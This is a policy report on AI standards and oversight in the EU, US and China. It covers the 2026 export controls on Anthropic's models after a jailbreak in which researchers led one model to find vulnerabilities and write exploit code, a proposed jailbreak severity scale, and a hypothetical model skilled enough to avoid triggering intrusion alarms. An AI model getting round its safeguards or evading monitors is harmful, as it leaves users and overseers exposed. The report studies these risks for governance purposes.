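The harmonised standards now being written cover high-risk systems. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It relies instead on a Code of Practice that it published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The experts began in the autumn of 2024 and finished in under a year, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. They moved quickly partly because a few independent chairs controlled the text and no national vote was needed afterward.

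As the European Parliament points out, the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. Signatories can use the Code to show how they comply, but the Commission can still disagree.

Much of the safety chapter regulates how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, under which a provider must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

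An inspector can check the first requirement from an organisation chart and a few interviews. The second is harder to check because nobody has established how much computing power a safety team needs, and a "healthy" culture is harder still. The Commission's publication offers priorities for all three and a detailed checklist for the first. This is useful, but it also shows that a short, quickly written rule can leave much of the interpretation until later.

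### The United States: frameworks and early drafts

NIST's main document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress requested in a 2020 law and NIST published in January 2023 after about 18 months of drafts, workshops and public comment. The framework has four functions. A bank that wants to use AI in lending would apply them roughly as follows:

1. **Govern**: decide who is responsible for the system and who can stop it.
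2. **Map**: describe what the system is for, whose applications it will affect and how it could go wrong.
3. **Measure**: test its errors, including whether they fall more heavily on some groups.
4. **Manage**: decide which problems to fix first, and withdraw the system if they are too serious.

NIST does not certify anyone against the framework and sets no pass mark. A bank, for example, can adopt only the parts it finds useful. This flexibility has helped the framework spread, but it makes the claim "we follow the NIST framework" almost impossible to check.

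The framework is also easier for politicians to change than an international standard. In 2025 the White House could tell NIST which topics to remove from it, but the US government would have to persuade other countries to make a similar change to an ISO standard. This protection from quick changes by a single government is one advantage of slow consensus.

In 2025 NIST also began writing "zero drafts", early texts that it offers to private standards bodies as a starting point. The first topics included documenting models and datasets, and testing AI systems. Starting with a decent draft can save a committee months. It also gives NIST influence over the structure of the standard, though the committee can still rewrite or ignore the draft.

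NIST's newest effort concerns AI agents. CAISI launched it on 17 February 2026, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Its three parts are supporting industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, encouraging open-source protocols, and funding or conducting research on agents' security and identity.

Identity is a good example of why AI agents need new standards. When an agent asks a bank to move money, the bank needs to know which customer it acts for, what that customer has allowed and how to cancel the permission. If every bank designs its own system for this, developers must build a separate connection to each one, and attackers will look for the weakest system.

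NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April, and planned meetings starting in April on obstacles to adoption in particular industries. The launch announcement promised guidelines "in the months ahead" but gave no dates. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advised institutions to take part early because practical standards may later influence government purchasing and supervisors' decisions.

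Industry can move much faster when it wants to. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open method for connecting models to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about six months. Companies adopt a connection protocol because it makes their products more useful. They have less reason to quickly adopt a security standard that adds costs, so the protocol's fast uptake is a poor guide to how fast such a standard would spread.

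### China: standards under state direction

China has mandatory national standards, prefixed "GB", and recommended ones, prefixed "GB/T". The law reserves mandatory standards for matters such as health, safety and national security. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes many of the standards that affect AI developers. Companies, universities and state laboratories take part, but the committee follows the government's priorities, especially those of the internet regulator.

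The committee often begins with a quick technical document and turns it into a national standard later. TC260-003, which contains the 5% limit on "illegal and negative" training data, appeared in early 2024. A recommended standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025. This standard is formally optional, but developers have a strong reason to comply because the regulator decides whether they can offer a model to the public.

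The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. Officials released a draft in September 2024, published the final version in March 2025 and enforced it from 1 September 2025, together with rules from the internet regulator. The standard requires visible or audible labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video. The height of label text on an image must be at least 5% of the image's shorter side. Files must also carry a hidden label in their metadata, which records that AI made the content and identifies the service that produced it.

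An inspector can check for labels and metadata with simple software, but not for a "healthy risk culture". The labeling requirements are also easy to evade, so the standard is better at informing honest users than at stopping careful fraudsters. A user can crop an image or strip its metadata, and someone running a downloaded model can leave the labels out.

The EU's comparable duty to mark AI-generated content began in August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, so China was about a year ahead. The difference is partly due to the subject, since agreeing on the size of a label is easier than agreeing on how to manage risk. It is also partly political, since Chinese officials can settle a dispute by instruction, while JTC 21 has to persuade its members. The drawback of the Chinese method is that critics outside the government have little power to change a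 bad rule.

### Early or late, process or performance

NIST warned in 2019 against setting standards too early or too late, but a government can't tell from that warning when to start. It helps to separate the material that changes slowly from the material that changes quickly. Definitions, record-keeping and incident reports change slowly, so a committee can standardise them now. Attack methods and pass marks become outdated within months, as UK AISI found with its Zero Energy network, so they belong in shorter documents that an evaluation institute can revise without another three-year voting process.

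A similar division helps in choosing between process and performance standards. Rules about a company's procedures, like most of those in ISO/IEC 42001, can remain applicable through several generations of models. Rules about what a product achieves, like China's labelling standard, are closer to what the public cares about but need a reliable test.

The European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards favours performance requirements. A standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties rather than for a company's competence or resources, and its tests should be reproducible. The AI Act's requirement for a quality management system is hard to reconcile with this, as is the Code's rule about resources for safety teams. For now, committees can often write only process rules, because there is no agreed test for risks such as loss of control.

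A government can connect standards to evaluations by requiring companies to run the current version of a named test and act on the result. The requirement then stays the same while testers replace the tasks in the test. But whoever updates the test also changes what the law requires in practice, so the public needs notice of each change and a way to object.

### Free or paid texts

In March 2026 the German standards body DIN (2026) was selling the draft of EN 18286 at prices starting from €149.80. Even for a small company that needs ten such documents, that is little compared with the cost of compliance. The price matters more to a journalist, a union official or a rejected job applicant who wants to know which rules a system had to meet.

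Standards bodies use sales to pay for meetings, editing and staff, so governments or members would have to replace that income if the texts were free. The EU's Court of Justice nevertheless ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justified access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would provide them free through dedicated repositories. The case for free access is very strong once a government gives a private text legal effect, and the loss of sales income is a reason to fund the standards body rather than charge readers.

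The court's ruling concerned finished standards. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes and agendas because they have no legal effect. It also argues that releasing preparatory texts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. But the public can seldom learn from a finished standard why a committee rejected a stronger requirement, and can read the standard only after the decision has been made.

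### Do companies dominate?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes and its members' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

The Commission replied that, in a March 2025 survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is some evidence against the charge but does not settle it. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission has no official figures of its own. "Independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies. A head count also does not measure how much each person writes, and an expert whose employer pays for two days a week will usually write more than a volunteer.

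The posts that outsiders hold are better evidence that they have some influence. The convenor of the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment comes from Small Business Standards. ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start. ECOS, by contrast, seems mainly to monitor the work. The Commission's evaluation found that these organisations still struggle with long procedures, costs and a shortage of people who understand standardisation.

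There are also good reasons to include industry. Companies build the systems and will have to use the standards, and standards written without them could require tests that nobody can perform. The Commission refused to apply its own expert groups' rule that members must have no conflict of interest, because the rule would exclude AI providers. This is a stronger argument against excluding companies than against disclosing who takes part, since publishing participants' names and employers would exclude no one.

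In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission pointed out that the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct includes transparency. The code also restricts participants from revealing a speaker's identity or employer outside the official minutes. Such a rule can make people more candid, but it gives lobbyists the same protection as engineers who are nervous about speaking openly.

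The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and judged that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them. She still urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. Her finding of no maladministration does not show that companies lack undue influence.

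### Rights in a technical committee

Even a perfectly balanced committee would still find some questions difficult. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Software that picks exactly the qualified people selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. It fails a standard that requires equal selection rates, but passes one that requires qualified men and women to have the same chance of selection. If earlier discrimination affected who gained the qualifications, the second standard may preserve its effects.

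An engineer can calculate both measures but has no special authority to say which one equal treatment requires. The choice affects people's rights, and in a democracy people would normally expect a legislature or court to make it. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman gave the possible effect on fundamental rights as one reason openness in these committees matters.

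The Commission replies that the committee's decision is not final. Anyone can comment during the enquiry, officials check the resulting standard against the law, and governments or the Parliament can object after citation. These safeguards should catch a standard that plainly contradicts the Act, but they are less likely to catch the committee's choice of one defensible measure when others were available, because officials would find nothing unlawful in it.

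The Commission's checklist adds to the difficulty because a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but also avoid interpreting the law. A committee can usually do both when it specifies the strength of a cable. But a precise limit on bias in hiring is an interpretation of the law, and a vague one lets the company that sells the software decide how much bias is acceptable.

A committee can reduce the problem by standardising how bias is measured and leaving legislators, regulators or courts to decide which differences are unacceptable in hiring, lending or policing. The standard could define several measures of bias, require companies to report all of them for each affected group, and specify how large the samples must be. Companies would get less certainty than they want from a harmonised standard, at least until those decisions are made, and they would have fewer opportunities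 to decide for themselves which differences are acceptable.

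## Deciding what follows from a test result

A standard can specify how testers measure a danger, but someone still has to decide what happens to the developer after a bad result. A government that hasn't chosen its response in advance will have to improvise, as the US government did for much of 2026.

### From private feedback to a ban

| Consequence | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
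| Private feedback | Testers tell the developer what they found | The developer can ignore it |
| Publication | Customers and other governments learn the result | Details may help attackers |
| Procurement condition | Agencies buy only models that pass | Little effect on a firm with few government customers |
| External audit | An outsider checks the developer's controls | A firm that chooses its auditor may choose a lenient one |
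| Review period | Officials examine the model before release | Time may run out before they finish |
| Order to fix or withdraw | The developer must change or remove the model | Little use once people have downloaded the weights |
| Ban on release or export | The developer may not offer the model, or not abroad | Very costly if the test was wrong |

The consequences near the bottom need better evidence, because a test for a rare danger can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that five of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 models, it will flag on average 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 harmless ones. About two-thirds of bans based on that test alone would therefore be mistakes (9.5 ÷ 14).

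A second test with the same error rates, and with errors unrelated to the first, would flag 4.05 of those dangerous models and 0.95 of the harmless ones. About 81% of the models that failed both tests would then be dangerous. It therefore makes sense to respond to a first failed test with private feedback or a short pause, and to save stronger measures for a result that a separate team has confirmed. If the possible harm is great enough, a government may reasonably take those stronger measures before the result is confirmed.

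### One model in four systems

Imagine a model called Heron. Its training takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, only its developer holds the weights, and tests show it can break into a defended company network. Its safeguards stop most but not all requests for help with an attack. Suppose a developer in each of four places finishes Heron on 1 March and wants to release it on 1 May.

In the United States, the developer can ask whether Heron is a "covered frontier model", which security agencies decide with a classified test. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Order 14409) then allows the developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive the model. These partners can start repairing their software before the launch, which should help protect critical infrastructure. If they need two weeks with Heron before 1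 May, the developer has to submit it by about 18 March to allow the full 30 days of government access. Officials who dislike the results can't use the order to stop the launch, because it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

In the European Union, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that Heron will reach it. Heron needs 30 times that much compute, so the duty will probably arise before training ends. The developer must assess and reduce the risks itself, and if it has done so by 1 May, it can release Heron that day without waiting for approval.

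The AI Office can afterwards obtain documents and evaluate Heron. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer with annual sales of $50 billion could be fined up to 3% of those sales, or $1.5 billion, for refusing. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

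In China, the developer must register Heron and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public, which reportedly takes one to three months. To pass under TC260-003, the technical document that also limits harmful training data, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Heron could meet these targets despite its hacking skill, because they concern the content of its answers rather than what it can do with tools.

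In Britain, the developer can choose whether to offer UK AISI early access. UK AISI would report any weaknesses to the developer and might publish some of its findings. It could also warn the National Cyber Security Centre, but Britain has no AI law that would let a minister delay Heron.

Heron could therefore reach the public on 1 May in all four places. The EU and China have rules written in advance for dealing with it if it proves dangerous after release. In June 2026, the US government found a power of its own in export control law.

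### Who decided in Washington

| 2026 | Decision | Who decided | Part that tests played |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Restrict Mythos Preview | Anthropic | The model's hacking ability was the reason |
| 2 June | Ask for up to 30 days' access to new models | President Trump, after industry objections | Mythos prompted the order, but the number was a compromise |
| 12 June | Put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, amid competing advice from senior officials | One outside report of a jailbreak; government tests seem to have counted for little |
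| 25 June | Limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices, with OpenAI's agreement | No published result |
| 26–30 June | Ease and then lift the export controls | Commerce Department, under pressure from other officials | Tests of new safeguards, alongside negotiation |
| Early July | Clear GPT-5.6 | White House | Technical tests, alongside talks |

Anthropic made the first decision itself in April, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The discovery alarmed officials who had until then opposed most regulation of AI.

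An early, unsigned draft of the president's order would have made government vetting compulsory, Tom's Hardware reports. A later draft allowed up to 90 days for it. In May, shortly before a planned signing, David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, called him to warn that the order would slow innovation and help China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Technology companies wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed up to 30.

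The number came from bargaining rather than from a study of how long good testing takes. UK AISI later completed its hardest cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so two weeks can be enough for a prepared team testing for one danger. Testing for several dangers, following up on unexpected results and checking the developer's fixes take longer, which is a good argument for 30 days.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

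On 9 June, a week after the president signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

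On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The officials' letter gave no details of their concern, and they described the evidence only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American companies and the cyber defenders who were using Mythos. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

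Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the controls denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic has an interest in the results, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could check them.

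Officials had some reason to act quickly. Fable had the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, and on 12 June nobody could be sure that a narrow jailbreak would stay narrow. A pause of a few days for a second test would have been defensible. But officials should have told Anthropic in writing what would end the pause and what the problem was, so that the company could start fixing it.

CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

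On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often than before. China's rule against refusing too many acceptable questions is meant to limit this kind of error, and the American framework has no known equivalent.

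According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, the test results were evidence against the ban. The public has only Anthropic's account, because officials had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached commitments when he lifted the controls. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (The Straits Times) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick also wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The word "approve" suggests a licensing decision,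 although the system supposedly has no licences.

### Judging how bad a jailbreak is

The episode might have gone differently if the government and Anthropic had already agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic is now drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do.
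- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain and breadth. It might score higher for ease, since Anthropic said it essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. A system that averaged the four scores might therefore rate the jailbreak as moderately serious, while one that considered the other scores only if capability gain was high would rate it as minor. The second method seems better for deciding whether to withdraw a model, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have does little harm, however easy it is. Ease could matter more when deciding what the developer should repair first.

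The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so the government should set the score at which it will act. Anthropic has promised to begin emergency measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Nobody has yet agreed on a response to the wide range of less severe cases.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

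While Fable was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time a US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick also called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to release the model publicly without approval. The government had just forced a rival's models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order.

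OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. It had been discussing the model with officials for a month and had not expected such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI assessed the model as below the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a wider release after technical testing and talks with executives. OpenAI planned that release for 9 July.

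A two-week delay seems modest for a model with new cyber abilities, and testing apparently played a larger part than it had with Fable. But officials published neither the test results nor the standard they applied, so another developer could learn that the government might ask for a delay, but not which abilities would lead to one.

### A framework nobody can read

The White House presented its finished framework to leading AI companies on 4 August but has not published it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes some of its reported contents. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a version of the model that is as close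 to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several agencies then review it.

During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who uses it and limits on employee access. If the reports are accurate, these rules would partly address the danger of internal use before release, which a pre-release review can easily miss. Companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before they sell it, and an unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July. But the limits would apply only during the review, so a company could use the model freely until submitting it.

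The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework. The government responded with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the secrecy will make people suspicious of every outcome. They may suspect favouritism if the government approves a model and a political grudge if it objects to one. Officials could avoid much of this suspicion by publishing a short explanation after each decision.

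### Choosing the trusted partners

Early access to a model such as Mythos is valuable. Suppose two banks use the same software, and only one is a trusted partner. The partner can spend two weeks finding and repairing flaws before attackers get the model, while the other bank has to start on the day of release. A security company with early access could also develop a product before its competitors have seen the model.

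Order 14409 directs the government and developers to choose the partners together, to promote innovation and the security of critical infrastructure, but it gives no criteria for choosing between applicants. The Straits Times reported that Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked the idea of "the government picking the customers". The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the arrangement may create a tier of companies with privileged access to the best models.

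Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that an administration could use the choice of partners against companies it is in conflict with. His fear has some basis, since the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept defence contractors from using its technology. In August a federal court ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Given this history, many people will suspect that politics influenced the decision on Fable when officials give no reasons, though none of it proves that politics did.

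Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology supports early testing by operators of critical infrastructure, but told Engadget that an opaque process could let an administration use security as a pretext. The government could reduce this risk with fairly little effort by publishing its requirements for partners, such as responsibility for important systems and a team able to repair them, limiting early access to defensive work, and giving rejected applicants a reason and a chance to appeal. Some partners' names might have to stay secret, because attackers could use a list to work out which organisations had not had early access.

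### What a delay costs

The industry's main argument against long reviews is that they help China. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind American ones. A 14-day wait is roughly 6% of such a lead, a 30-day wait 12%, and a 90-day wait 37%.

These figures overstate the loss, because a developer's engineers can work on the next model while officials test the current one. The developer can also use the time for its own final checks. It mainly loses sales, some of them to rivals. That is a cost to the company, but it is not the same as the country losing its technological leadership.

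OpenAI makes a better argument in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* when it complains that a government access process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Early access for trusted partners helps only the defenders who are included. A small hospital may have neither early access nor the staff to use it. Each extra week of review therefore needs to produce a result, such as a repaired safeguard or a warning to software makers.

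### Pledges and legal duties

A pledge can take effect quickly and is easy to change, but it depends on the continued goodwill of the companies and the government. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, welcomed Order 14409 but wanted the government to have the power to block models that pose an unacceptable national security risk. Anthropic, which had just faced something close to such a block, said it also supported the power if it was part of a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts".

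Voluntary testing may become mandatory in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that a practice most leading companies adopt can become a standard of care. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, a court might ask why its developer skipped a review that its competitors had accepted. Customers and insurers may ask the same question before anything goes wrong. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than President Biden's policy.

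This criticism is persuasive about the events of June and July. Anthropic and OpenAI had to satisfy officials before they could release their models widely, as they would under a licensing law, but without the usual protections of a deadline, a requirement to give reasons and a right of appeal. A narrow legal duty with these protections could burden developers less than a pledge backed by the threat of export controls. However, legislators might write a broad duty and then find it hard to repeal.

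### The White House accord

On 29 September the president and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from hacking, biology and chemistry.
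2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that someone acts on them.

The president called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it. The National Law Review adds that it sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors, specifies no test methods and does not require audit reports to be published. It also does not specify what the directors must do about a serious problem.

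As with an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, a company could pass without anyone measuring what its model can do. Heron's auditor might confirm that the alarms that detect intrusions by the model are working, but that is less reassuring if the model is skilled enough to avoid setting them off.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the companies' first deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

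Under these deadlines, auditors may start a month before there are standards to check the company against. The directors could meet on the day the standards come into force, when there would be almost no record of compliance to review. Such meetings may still be useful for planning, but they will not show whether the controls work. By spring, better evidence would be a published description of what each auditor examined, what problems it found and how many the company had fixed.

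### An industry regulator for AI

In finance, companies normally pay their own auditors, while outside bodies set the auditors' standards and inspect their work. Some people want a similar arrangement for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokerage firms fund and must obey. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

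The idea spread quickly. An article in Lawfare says that its author proposed an AI version in April and that Google published one in June. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed his own in July and hoped the new body would be working before the end of the year. Under his plan, independent technical experts would review models, and the body would develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories, according to Claims Journal (2026). That month the White House was considering a version that Bessent had helped develop, in which the SEC would supervise the body, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis’ FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). The accord that followed in September includes no such body.

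An industry regulator could pay better salaries than a government agency and update its tests without waiting for Congress. The Cato Institute suggests that such a regulator could accredit evaluators to test frontier models before release, monitor them afterwards and audit developers' risk management. Its oversight could be limited to particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, and need not cover every model.

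But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while only about half a dozen companies make the leading American models. If six companies each paid a sixth of the budget, any one of them could cause a crisis by threatening to leave. Membership and fees would therefore have to be compulsory. Choosing a supervisor is also awkward. Fortune notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such a body, but the SEC's expertise is in securities, not malware or pathogens.

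The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that FINRA is unconstitutional. Critics argue that a private organisation should not exercise government power without close public control. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI regulator with the power to block a release would probably face a similar challenge. Congress could require a federal agency to approve each block, which would make the system legally safer but reduce its speed advantage.

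### Auditors with a federal licence

The draft Great American AI Act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire at least one federally licensed auditor. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the auditors would assess whether a company had done enough to reduce catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Federal and state authorities would enforce the law together.

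The bill's sponsors see private auditors as more agile than a federal regulator. Licensing would also fix one of the accord's main weaknesses, since the government could reject an auditor that lacked skill or independence. Auditors would still have an interest in keeping their clients, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences.

The draft bill would have audits done twice a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A developer that released a model every three months could release one or two between audits. Requiring an extra check whenever a model gains an important new ability would make more sense. The draft would also protect auditors from some lawsuits. This could make them more willing to take on risky clients and write frank reports, but it would also reduce their legal risk from careless work.

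The fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million. A single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or about 0.7% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales. That is less than a quarter of the EU's maximum, though the combined fines for several violations at once could reach it.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would restrict state laws on frontier AI for three years in exchange for these federal duties. If the restriction began immediately and the centre took a year to license its first auditors, developers would spend that year with weaker state rules and no federal audits. Congress could avoid this by delaying the restriction until enough auditors were licensed.

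Even then, a developer would be free to ignore its auditor's recommendations. Congress could allow this for minor findings but require a developer that rejected a recommendation about a serious finding to notify the government and wait, perhaps 30 days, before releasing the model. Officials would then have time to get a second test before deciding whether to intervene.

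## Competing and cooperating over international standards

A government can set the consequences of a bad test result within its own borders, but developers sell the same models in dozens of countries. Governments therefore compete to get other countries to adopt their standards. They also cooperate when they need the same information, such as whether a new model can help someone build a weapon.

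### How a country gains influence

A country gains influence in ISO and IEC mainly by doing the work of writing standards. Suppose China's standards body wants an international standard for testing customer-service chatbots. It sends a proposal to SC 42, the joint committee on AI, usually with an outline or a first draft. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the proposal, and at least five must promise experts. If it passes, China will normally supply the project leader, and the other members will spend the next few years commenting on China's draft.

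| Role | What the holder can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Choose the subject and often write the first draft | Other members must vote to start and supply experts |
| Project leader or editor | Word the text and suggest answers to comments | The other experts can reject the wording |
| Convenor of a working group | Run the meetings and judge when experts agree | Must act neutrally |
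| Secretariat | Plan the committee's work, circulate drafts and organise votes | Must act neutrally |
| Voting member | Approve or reject a draft | One vote per country |

Because every country has one vote, the EU's 27 members can easily outvote China or the United States when they agree with one another.

Companies can join the ITU and submit drafts, but only governments can vote. Votes are rare. Many technical recommendations pass if nobody objects during a four-week comment period, so a country that sends no experts may not notice a text until it is nearly finished. By 2021 China held more than 30% of the leadership posts in the ITU's technical committees and the United States held less than 8%, according to AEI's *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will*. The article attributes the gap partly to Western companies cutting their travel budgets during the recession that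 began in 2008.

### From the committee to the market

Trade law gives international standards some legal weight. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates a product must normally base its rules on any relevant international standard. It can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. The agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to a hospital scanner with built-in AI than to an online chatbot.

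Purchasing is a quicker way to make a standard compulsory, because a ministry can bind every bidder to it by citing it in a tender, without any new law. Philippe Metzger, the head of the IEC, said in July 2026 that following international standards gives a company access to markets and makes it "more bankable" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026).

Exported AI systems can also spread their makers' standards, as the White House hopes American ones will. Companies such as Huawei have important positions in the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that this gives Beijing leverage over standards there. It also notes that Chinese systems are often cheaper and quicker to install than Western ones, so buyers have their own good reasons to choose them.

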